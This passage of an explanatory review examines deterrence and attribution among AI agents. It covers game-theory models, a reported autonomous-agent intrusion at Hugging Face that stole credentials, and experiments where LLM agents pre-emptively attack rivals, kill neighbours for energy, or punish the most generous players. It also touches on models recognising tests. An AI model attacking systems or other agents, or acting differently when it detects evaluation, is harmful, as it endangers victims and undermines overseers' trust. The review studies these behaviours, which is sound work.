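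A's additional attacks then make C look less guilty, which encourages C to attack more. This feedback is limited because suspicion depends on how often the agents attack relative to one another. If every agent doubled its attacks, their relative rates would stay the same, and each would be slightly more suspect because a smaller share of alarms would be false.

A defender that watches only its most aggressive rival encourages everyone else to attack. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. An attacker may also plant evidence against a likely suspect. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers do best to imitate agents that are aggressive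 and easy to identify, because the victim will readily believe those agents are guilty.

AI agents may be easy to imitate. Copies of the same model are likely to work similarly, so evidence that points to a model may not show which copy attacked or who was running it.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

It seems obvious that a victim should want the best possible evidence, but better evidence can lead to more attacks. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, B has two kinds of alarm, and an upgrade lets it notice every attack by A:

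| | No alarm | Alarm 1 | Alarm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A attacks, before the upgrade** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **A attacks, after the upgrade** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **C attacks, before or after** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Retaliation lowers an attacker's payoff by 1, and B retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. When A has the chance to attack, it would gain 1 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2. C would gain either 1 or 0.25, each with probability 0.5.

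Before the upgrade, only an attack by C can trigger alarm 2, and alarm 1 means that A attacked with 76% probability, so B retaliates after either alarm. A faces retaliation for two-thirds of its attacks, and C for one-third. Each therefore attacks only when it would gain 1, so A attacks at 80% of its opportunities and C at 50%.

After the upgrade, alarm 2 could mean that either agent attacked, so B no longer retaliates after it, and C attacks at every chance. C then accounts for more of the attacks that trigger alarm 1, which lowers the probability that A is guilty after that alarm to 62%. B therefore stops retaliating after alarm 1 too, A also attacks at every chance, and B notices more attacks than before the upgrade but punishes none of them.

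Better evidence can also backfire when there is only one suspect. Suppose that A would gain 1/3 from an attack, and that B retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that A attacked. B's alarm goes off in three-quarters of attacks, and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium, A attacks a quarter of the time, so an alarm is as likely to be real as false.

B then learns to recognise a piece of code that appears in a quarter of A's attacks and never otherwise. The code proves that A attacked, but it appears too rarely to deter A by itself. An alarm without the code now seems more likely to be false, so B is less willing to act on it. A now attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter. If attacks do enough damage, B would have been better off not knowing about the code.

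Other improvements always help in this model, including reducing false alarms and noticing more attacks without confusing one attacker with another. Missing an attack can even be better than detecting it and suspecting the wrong agent.

A defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation, because every attacker then attacks less often. But the best policy may retaliate less after an ambiguous alarm than the defender would without that commitment, because such an alarm is more likely to be false when attacks are rarer. AI agents that can bind themselves with the programs described earlier might keep to such a policy better than governments. But the programs would have to follow it even when the evidence cast doubt on the suspect's guilt.

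Gaining a milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence. If B acquires a weapon that does less harm to a wrongly accused agent, it may use that weapon in doubtful cases where it would otherwise have used a stronger one, so attackers have less to fear. In the model, a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but the model leaves out other dangers of having such weapons.

In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) consider a defender that can't reliably identify who attacked it but can advertise its ability to retaliate. They find that advertising this ability sometimes deters an attacker.

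### When a victim says nothing

A victim that knows who attacked it may still decide not to blame the attacker. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this as a blame game. Player A decides whether to attack player B, and B then decides whether to blame A. Blame hurts A only if A is vulnerable, for instance because B can strike back or A has a reputation to lose. B may not know whether A is vulnerable.

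Suppose that B's payoff is 2 for blaming a vulnerable attacker, −4 for blaming an invulnerable one, and −1 for saying nothing. If v is the probability that A is vulnerable, B's expected payoff from blaming A is 2v − 4(1 − v), which is better than −1 if v is above 1/2. If an angry public lowers the payoff for silence to −3, B blames A whenever v is above 1/6.

In this model, better attribution does not deter an attacker that has nothing to fear from blame. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not accuse Israel of destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew Israel was responsible, but making an accusation it could not back up would have made it look weak.

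The attacker has to guess what the victim knows. Suppose A is vulnerable, and would gain 1 from an attack but lose 4 if B blamed A for it. Suppose also that B is too unsure whether A is vulnerable to blame A on suspicion alone. Then A holds back only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B knows enough to blame A anyway.

A mistaken accusation can also end a peace that both sides wanted. If an outsider attacks B, and B blames and punishes A, A may treat the punishment as an attack and retaliate. In 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, American investigators blamed Iraq for attacks on military computers. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

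Edwards and colleagues think that peace is more stable if both sides become better at attribution. One reason is that an agent that can't identify its attackers expects to be a victim, so it may decide that it has little to lose by attacking first. This result doesn't conflict with that of Baliga and colleagues, because the blame game has only one suspect and no false alarms, so better evidence can't backfire in either of the ways it did in their model. Groups of AI agents are likely to have many suspects and frequent false alarms, so the less optimistic model of Baliga and colleagues is the better guide to them.

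### Voting on whether to retaliate

Several agents that defend one another could pool their evidence and vote before retaliating. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies voting rules for a coalition of states that jointly owns its weapons. Requiring more votes makes the coalition less likely to retaliate after a false alarm, but it also lets more attacks go unpunished.

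Suppose that there are four members. Each votes to retaliate with probability 0.85 after a real attack and 0.05 after a false alarm, independently of the others. Aambø's formula then gives these results:

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| **2** | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| **3** | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| **4** | 52.2% | Less than 0.001% |

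If retaliation requires all four coalition members' votes, one doubtful member can block it, and an attacker can expect to escape almost half the time. An attacker that gains 3 if it escapes and loses 1 otherwise would attack under this rule, but not under any of the others.

Aambø compares the rules across fourteen sets of probabilities and finds that requiring two votes usually works best. Each rule's score is its rate of retaliation after real attacks minus its rate after false alarms, so the score doesn't depend on how often attacks or false alarms happen. If crashes and other accidents are much more common than attacks, a stricter rule may be better. Across 100 false alarms, the coalition has about a 76% chance of retaliating at least once if it needs two votes, but only about a 5% chance if it needs three.

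The benefit of voting depends on members making different mistakes, and Aambø admits that independent votes are highly unlikely in practice. If four AI agents used the same monitoring software and always reached the same conclusion, the coalition would retaliate after 85% of attacks and 5% of false alarms under every voting rule, just as a single agent would. Copies of one model might come close to this, so a coalition of different systems would probably judge attacks better.

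### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a real attack that raised the problem of attribution. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, reported on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and run the intrusion from beginning to end. In previous attacks, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), people had used AI for individual tasks, such as writing deceptive emails.

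Axios reported that the system took tens of thousands of automated actions and stole credentials for internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with its public models or data sets.

The victim was a company, not another AI agent, and the incident does not show whether a threat of retaliation would have restrained the attackers. But it does show that the question of who attacked can have several answers. Hugging Face could say within days that the attacker was an AI system, but a victim needs to know much more than that before it retaliates. It would also have to find out who was running the agents, and then choose whether to punish that operator, the agents themselves or the model they ran on. Agents that care only about completing a task may not mind if their operator is punished for what they do.

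An operator may be better able than the victim to trace an attack to its own agents, because it can search records that the victim would never see. But it has less reason to search them, or to publish what it finds, if it expects severe retaliation. Threats meant to deter attacks may therefore also discourage operators from admitting to the attacks that still happen.

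## How do AI agents behave when they are able to attack one another?

The game-theoretic models so far describe what agents would do if they chose the actions with the highest payoffs. Real AI systems may not reason like that, so researchers have begun to test agents built on large language models in games and simulated worlds where they can attack each other.

### An attack-or-wait game

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same language model play a repeated game against each other. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. If either attacks, the game ends. Otherwise it continues for up to ten periods, though the agents don't know how many there will be.

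The agents see a ranking of outcomes instead of numbers. The best outcome is to attack a rival that does nothing, followed by mutual restraint and then mutual attack. The worst is to do nothing while the rival attacks. The raiding game described earlier has the same ranking.

Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. He added a third agent, announced that there would be exactly ten periods, or let the agents post public messages. He ran each version 20 times with each of four models, which makes 320 games. His results imply these shares of games that ended in war:

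| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known last period | Public messages | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96.3% |
| **Gemini** | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 85% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% | 75% |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 32.5% |
| **All models** | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% | 72.2% |

Of the 52 wars in the basic game, 51 began in the first period, before either agent had done anything the other could respond to. Only one of the 29 games that got through the first period peacefully ended in war.

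An attack ends the game, so the victim can't retaliate. The experiment therefore tests pre-emption (attacking for fear that the rival will attack first) and the temptation to surprise a peaceful rival. It can't show whether the threat of retaliation would have restrained the agents.

The agents also explained their choices. In one game, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet argued that an attack would give up a series of good outcomes for a single better one. Either argument can be right, because the prompt doesn't specify whether payoffs add up across periods. Suppose they do, the payoffs are those of the raiding game, the discount factor, δ, is 0.9, and an agent gets nothing after the game ends. Lasting peace is then worth 30 and a successful surprise attack only 5, so an agent should wait unless it is at least 96% sure that its rival is about to attack.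 If only the current period counts, it should always attack. Some of the difference between GPT-5 and Sonnet may therefore come from how they interpreted the instructions rather than how warlike they are.

### What a third agent, a message and a deadline changed

A third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. GPT-5 Mini had wars in 75% of its basic games, the rate expected if each copy attacked half the time. With three such copies, the rate would be 87.5%. The same calculation for all four models gives an expected war rate of 71% in the three-agent games, and the actual rate was 81.3%. About a third of the increase can therefore be explained without any change in behaviour. Most of the rest came from Sonnet, which had no wars in the basic game but had them in six of its 20 three-agent games.

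Chupilkin attributes the drop in wars under public messages to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing suggests another cause. An agent can read its rival's message only in the next period, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first period, before any agent had read one. The basic game had 51 first-period wars, so nearly the whole difference between the two versions arose before messages could have had an effect. Perhaps the agents held back because they expected to be able to talk later, or perhaps the mere mention of messages made the game seem more cooperative. The messages may have helped to keep the peace afterwards, but peace that lasted through the first period was just as durable without them.

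In one of the more inventive messages, a GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it one period in advance. If both agents had followed such a rule, surprise attacks would have been impossible. But the promise wasn't binding, and an agent planning a surprise attack could have made the same one.

Announcing a last period had the largest effect. Every game ended in war, even between copies of Sonnet. Of the 80 wars, 60 began in the first period and only one began in the last. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, repeated a known number of times, backward induction recommends defecting from the first period. Several agents worked through that argument in their notes, and overall the agents followed it more closely than people usually do.

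But the textbook argument doesn't follow from the ranking given to the agents, because an attack in this game also cancels all later periods. Suppose a surprise attack yields 3.5 instead of 5, while mutual restraint still yields 3 and mutual attack 1. If both agents wait in period 9, each gets 3, and then 1 in period 10 when both attack. This total of 4 is more than the 3.5 from attacking in period 9, so peace until the last period is also an equilibrium. Gemini nevertheless concluded in one game that attacking from the start was the only subgame-perfect strategy, perhaps because it was repeating the standard answer to a familiar problem.

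### Two agents and not enough energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents in a small grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. The language-model agents use energy with every step, gain it by finding energy sources, and die if they run out. They can also talk, reproduce, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Their instructions describe these options but don't tell them to survive.

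The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Staying still used one unit per step, so each agent could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other immediately. The rules list no penalty for attacking and no chance of failure, so this is the case where A's chance of winning, p, is 1 and its cost of fighting, c_A, is 0. The agents had no future trade to protect, and there were no bystanders.

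Even so, five of the eight models never attacked. The table also includes a version in which the instructions had one more sentence, saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, and a separate test in which a lone agent had to cross deadly poison to fetch a treasure:

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
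| **GPT-4o** | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |

(The sharing column is for the version without the extra sentence.)

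Some attackers explained themselves to their victims. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away, although this shortened its life.

Attacks were less common in a larger simulation with up to 60 agents at once, where energy sources kept reappearing. GPT-4o often shared energy and attacked only occasionally. GPT-4.1 mini rarely shared and did not attack. This fits the idea that scarcity makes agents aggressive, though the two simulations also differed in length and number of agents.

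Masumori and Ikegami's results give only weak support to their claims that some models absorbed survival instincts from human writing during training and that larger models are more aggressive. If a drive to survive caused the attacks, the models that attacked should also have been the ones that refused to cross the poison. But three of the four models that usually refused never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which always crossed, attacked half the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Masumori and Ikegami count among the larger models, also never attacked.

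The samples are also very small. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials for each model, so GPT-4o's rate probably fell from five attacks in six trials to one in six with the extra sentence. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the fall as a sign that GPT-4o had treated the original situation as a real threat to its life. It could equally mean that GPT-4o responds to cues about what kind of story it is in. They found similar behaviour when the instructions said only "attack" instead of "kill".

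### Selfish agents among cooperative ones

Attackers in that world lost nothing by attacking, and with only two agents there was nobody else to object. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with a penalty for fighting and potential bystanders. Its eight agents, run by GPT-5 mini, live as prehistoric hunter-gatherers. They can gather plants, hunt, have children, talk, give each other health points, rob and fight.

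Of the eight agents, two are selfish, two care only about their family, two are reciprocal (they care about agents who are moral in the same way), and two care about everyone. Children inherit their parent's type. Agents live for at most 20 steps and each run lasts 80, so a type survives the run only if its agents have children.

An attack between equals uses one of the attacker's health points and succeeds 60% of the time. If it succeeds, the victim loses six. Killing a healthy agent with 20 points takes four successful attacks, or about seven attempts, so the attacker would lose about a third of its own health and gain none directly. Robbery, by contrast, transfers health to the robber, and only selfish agents tried it.

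Zhou and colleagues describe one violent run in detail, from a setting where food was scarce and every agent could see the others' types. In the first step, a reciprocal agent proposed that the others eliminate both selfish agents once they had built up their health. In the second, one selfish agent attacked the other because it reasoned that an agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor. The attacks continued for several steps, but the victim never hit back. It spent its turns trying to arrange joint hunts with the cooperative agents, who ignored it. In step 10, a family-minded agent that had joined the coalition killed the weakened victim. The coalition killed the first attacker in step 15, and neither selfish agent left any children.

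The coalition's behaviour is closer to a preventive war against future rivals than to bystanders punishing an aggressor or defending a victim. The reciprocal agent proposed killing the two agents before anyone had attacked, because of what they were rather than anything they had done. The coalition also killed the victim before it killed the aggressor.

Such killings were rare. The outcomes of all 20 runs give a better picture, counting a type as a survivor if any of its members were alive at the end:

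| Setting | Runs | Cares about everyone | Reciprocal | Family only | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plenty of food** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Scarce food** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Less time to talk** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Hidden types** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in four of the 20 runs, while agents that cared about everyone survived in 12. When types were hidden, selfish agents lasted about 30 steps longer, but the others eventually recognised them by their behaviour and stopped hunting with them. A bad reputation therefore had much of the same effect on selfish agents as violence did in the run above, and the other agents lost much less.

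The simulation is weaker evidence that aggression fails. Zhou and colleagues told the selfish agents that they were willing to lie, steal and fight, and that they would not help their own children. Newborns start with three health points and usually need a parent's help, so a selfish family line would have struggled even in a peaceful world. In the smaller settings, the differences between the cooperative types often depend on a single run. Zhou and colleagues repeated the plentiful-food setting with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and family-minded agents again did best. Those checks don't cover the setting in which the coalition formed.

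### Robbery and submission

An older simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), ended in a more orderly way. Nine agents lived in a world with little food, where they could farm, trade or rob each other. The title refers to *Leviathan*, in which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in constant conflict, and would give up their freedom to a ruler in return for safety.

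At first, the agents robbed each other. Over time, they submitted to stronger agents in exchange for protection, until one agent ruled them all and they traded peacefully. This is the peace described earlier, in which the stronger side sets the terms.

Dai and colleagues had built much of this into the agents. They gave each one levels of aggressiveness, greed and strength, and described it as self-interested but also wanting peace and stability. The models' training data very probably included writing about Hobbes as well. The simulation shows that language-model agents can act out his theory, but not that they would arrive at it by themselves.

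### Choices in high-stakes stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) used short stories instead of a simulated world, so it could test many more situations. Each of its 1,535 stories describes a serious choice with the structure of a well-known game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country decides the same thing. Two copies of a model take the two sides, and each chooses once without seeing the other's choice.

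Cobben and colleagues counted how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff. Across 15 models, this happened 61% of the time. Three of the games matter most for conflict:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 8% | 87% | 26% |
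| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| **Average of all 15** | 47% | 77% | 57% |

In chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a clash is the worst outcome for both sides. Several models that were nearly always hostile in the prisoner's dilemma became peaceful in chicken, and DeepSeek V3.2 went from 8% to 87%. This is the most direct sign in these five studies that language models hold back when a fight would hurt them more. The comparison is imperfect because the stories also differ in other ways, and in many of the chicken stories the total payoff is just as high when one side gives in to the other.

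The results are more worrying for the assurance game, where doubt about the other side is the only obstacle to peace. GPT-5.2 reached the best outcome in just 31% of these stories, even though it was playing against a copy of itself. This is the same problem as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The models' choices depended heavily on how Cobben and colleagues presented a game. When they added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they gave only the payoffs, the models chose the hostile option in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Chupilkin's game also has no story, which may partly explain its high rate of war. An AI agent in a real dispute would usually know a lot about who its rival was and what a fight would destroy.

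Cobben and colleagues also added text that described ways of reaching agreement. A trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games. Messages and binding contracts helped on average, but in the game of chicken the share of games that ended in a clash rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. This happened because a model that predicted its rival would give way often did not give way itself.

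### How far these results carry

A single sentence about a game may have changed GPT-4o's behaviour, and a list of payoffs made many models more hostile, so any one attack rate depends partly on the prompt's wording. Chupilkin used one wording for each version of his game, arguing that nobody could define the full set of possible prompts, let alone sample from it. That is true, but a handful of paraphrases would still have shown whether GPT-5's 95% result depended on the wording. Repeating the same prompt 20 times only measures how much a model's answers vary by chance. Cobben and colleagues reduce this problem by using many different stories, although a single model, GPT-5.1, both wrote the stories and selected which ones to keep.

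A model's behaviour in one setting is also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. GPT-4o was the most violent model in the energy experiment, yet it achieved the best outcome in 79% of the prisoner's dilemma stories. Claude models were fairly consistently peaceful in the three experiments that included them, but even Sonnet always went to war when the game had a known end.

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about game theory, so it is hard to tell whether they are reasoning about a situation or recalling the standard answer to a similar-looking one. Researchers could test this with games in which the standard answer is wrong, such as the version of Chupilkin's game where a surprise attack has a payoff of 3.5. The agents' written reasons aren't enough to tell, because a model can produce a familiar argument without having relied on it. Chupilkin warns against treating these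 reasons as a direct view of what the model was thinking.

None of the agents had anything real to lose, because an agent that "dies" on a grid is the same model afterwards. The models may well have noticed that the situation was artificial. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour, and found them in only about 0.3% of cases, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents sometimes break into real systems, but a single incident doesn't let us compare conditions, which is the main advantage of an experiment.

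Developers also replace models quickly. Two of the 15 models that Cobben and colleagues tested were no longer available when the team ran its repeat tests, and Chupilkin doesn't say which versions of Sonnet and Gemini he used. The attack rates in these studies therefore describe particular systems at particular times. Effects that appeared in every model are more likely to hold in later models, and the clearest is that a known final period led to war in all 80 games.

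## Do repetition, reputation and punishment make AI agents more cooperative?

In Chupilkin's game an attack ended play, so no agent could respond to it. Other researchers have let language-model agents respond to bad behaviour and measured whether the agents then behave better. The agents in these experiments don't fight. They share money, help strangers or compete for customers, and each is tempted to take more than its share. But the incentives resemble those of the raiding game, so the results help show whether AI agents respond to the prospect of retaliation as the theory assumes.

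The broadest comparison is CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues told six language models to collect as many points as possible for themselves. The models played four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2
- a trust game, in which one agent decides whether to invest in another's business and the other decides whether to share the returns
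- a public goods game, in which three agents decide whether to pay into a common pool that grows by half and is then split equally

In each game, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but game theory predicts that nobody will. The five recent models nearly always behaved as predicted, but GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Two of the recent models were not reasoning models, so training in step-by-step reasoning can't be the only cause of the failure to cooperate.

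### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game.

- **Repetition.** The same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. They see what everyone did in the last three rounds, so they can retaliate.
- **Reputation.** Agents meet a new partner every round and see how that partner recently treated others. In a fuller version they also see how those others had behaved, which helps them to tell an unprovoked betrayal from a justified one.
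- **Mediation.** An agent can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. In the raiding game, the mediator might hold back for both agents if both delegate, but raid on behalf of an agent that delegates alone.
- **Contracts.** Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. If a lone raider had to pay its victim 3, raiding a peaceful neighbour would yield 2 instead of 5, and each agent would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

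The agents write the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves. Each proposes one, all of them vote, and the most popular proposal goes into the game.

Suppose a game has a bad equilibrium, such as mutual raiding, and another outcome that every player prefers. Tewolde and colleagues prove that players can reach the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under either mediation or contracts. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also make this possible if another round is likely enough. For repetition, this is a simple case of the folk theorem. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so only an experiment can show which of them agents will use well.

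### What the mechanisms achieved

The table below shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, calculated from their average payoffs. Universal defection would score 0% and full cooperation 100%. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this share is also the rate of cooperation, because each cooperative choice adds the same amount to the total payoff.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
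|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| **Reputation** | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| **Reputation, fuller version** | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

Contracts did best overall, mainly because of their results in the public goods game. One likely reason is that an agent in a repeated public goods game can punish a free-rider only by contributing less itself, which also hurts the third agent, while a contract can fine only the free-rider. AI agents would face the same difficulty if they could retaliate only by damaging a network they all used.

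It also helped that a group needed only one good proposal, because weaker models could then benefit from a contract that a stronger one had written. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. Mediation did slightly worse because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

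Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others. Without a mechanism, this selection drove out the more cooperative models and reduced the share of the gain that the population achieved from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised the share to 99% or more. Competition between developers might therefore favour peaceful agents where such mechanisms exist and aggressive ones where they do not. But the simulation only changed how common the six models were, whereas real developers could train new agents to find loopholes in a contract.

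The ranking changed in an assurance game, where the best possible payoff was 5 and the agents averaged 3.7 without a mechanism. Contracts raised the average to 4.3, and the simpler form of reputation raised it to almost 5. Reputation was the least effective mechanism in the four dilemmas, but in this game the only obstacle was doubt about the other agent, which a good record removed. Records of past behaviour may therefore be more useful against wars that start from fear than against wars for gain.

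### Why a good record was worth so little

In the four dilemmas, cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round, even though each agent could see its new partner's record. Agents punished bad records, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so an agent gained nothing from a good record and had little to lose by spoiling it.

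Giving agents more information, as the fuller version of reputation did, made them less cooperative. Agents with changing partners cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

With fixed partners, varying the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference, as theory predicts. In CoopEval's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is at least 0.5. The result could also mean that the models ignore the future. Testing a value below 0.5, such as 0.3, would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

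### Gossip among strangers

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much better results from reputation by letting agents describe each other's behaviour in words. In their main game, one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help another. No two agents meet twice, so the agent that needed help can't retaliate or return the favour. When gossip is allowed, that agent can post a public message about what happened, in a tone that ranges from praise to harsh criticism.

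An agent that helps in one round may receive help in the next. If others help only agents with a good reputation, an agent benefits from keeping one when δ is at least what the helper gives up divided by what the recipient gains. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 4, δ must be at least 0.25. Without gossip, nobody else would learn of a refusal, so a selfish agent should never help.

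The agents knew that the game had no fixed end, and δ was 0.99:

| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat** | 0% | 94% |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |

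Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models. These behaved much as the theory predicts: they never helped without gossip, usually helped with it, and generally helped less when δ was lower. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept helping against their own interest. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more attentive to whether cooperation is in their interest, rather than less cooperative by nature. If so, the deterrence models may describe reasoning agents better than chat agents. The evidence is thin, though, because each model had only five runs, and each agent had only four chances to help per run.

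Gossip also worked fairly well when some agents were dishonest. In one test, two agents never helped anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience and so still ended up better off than the two colluders. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents knew beforehand which number meant approval. Even when the agents knew this, several models did worse than they had with written messages.

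This may partly explain why reputation worked better here than in CoopEval. Agents who read a message criticising another agent for refusing to help also learn what the community expects, whereas agents who see only a list of past moves have to judge those moves themselves. But the two studies used different games, and CoopEval mixed different models in one population, so the comparison doesn't prove that the messages made reputation work better.

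### Punishing the wrong agent

An agent with a bad reputation loses help that others would have given it. Punishment goes further, because the punisher pays to make the target worse off, which is closer to retaliation after an attack. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested it on models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which range in size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

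Four agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. In each round, they received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each of the four, so an agent lost 0.6 tokens for each one it contributed. In one version, each agent could then spend a token to remove three from another agent.

In experiments with people, punishment of this kind raised contributions in the last round from about 3 tokens to 15. It slightly lowered them among the models:

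| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last contribution without punishment | Last contribution with punishment | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and later dealt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 | 0.02 |
| **1.5** | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 | 0.02 |
| **3** | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| **7** | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 | −0.13 |
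| **14** | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 | 0.12 |
| **32** | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished the most generous agents more than the others. An agent saves 0.6 tokens by withholding one, and each punishment point removes three, so punishment makes contributing worthwhile only if each withheld token brings at least 0.2 more points. Punishing generous agents more gives agents even more reason to keep their tokens. In a conflict, the equivalent would be a bystander that retaliates against whoever was most peaceful.

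The last column gives the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next. These correlations are close to zero, which Teo takes as a sign that the agents did not retaliate. But they may have had no way to retaliate, because they were told that nobody would know who punished them, and the punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions, with no record of earlier punishments. The result therefore can't show what an agent would do if it knew who had harmed it.

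A threat deters an agent only if the agent notices it, connects it with its own behaviour and changes course. Larger models seem more likely to do this. In a separate test, Teo told agents what the others would contribute. For every extra token from the others, the largest model added about 0.5 to 0.7 of a token, roughly as people do, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model added at most about 0.2. Yet contributions did not rise, even though the largest model also aimed its punishment at low contributors.

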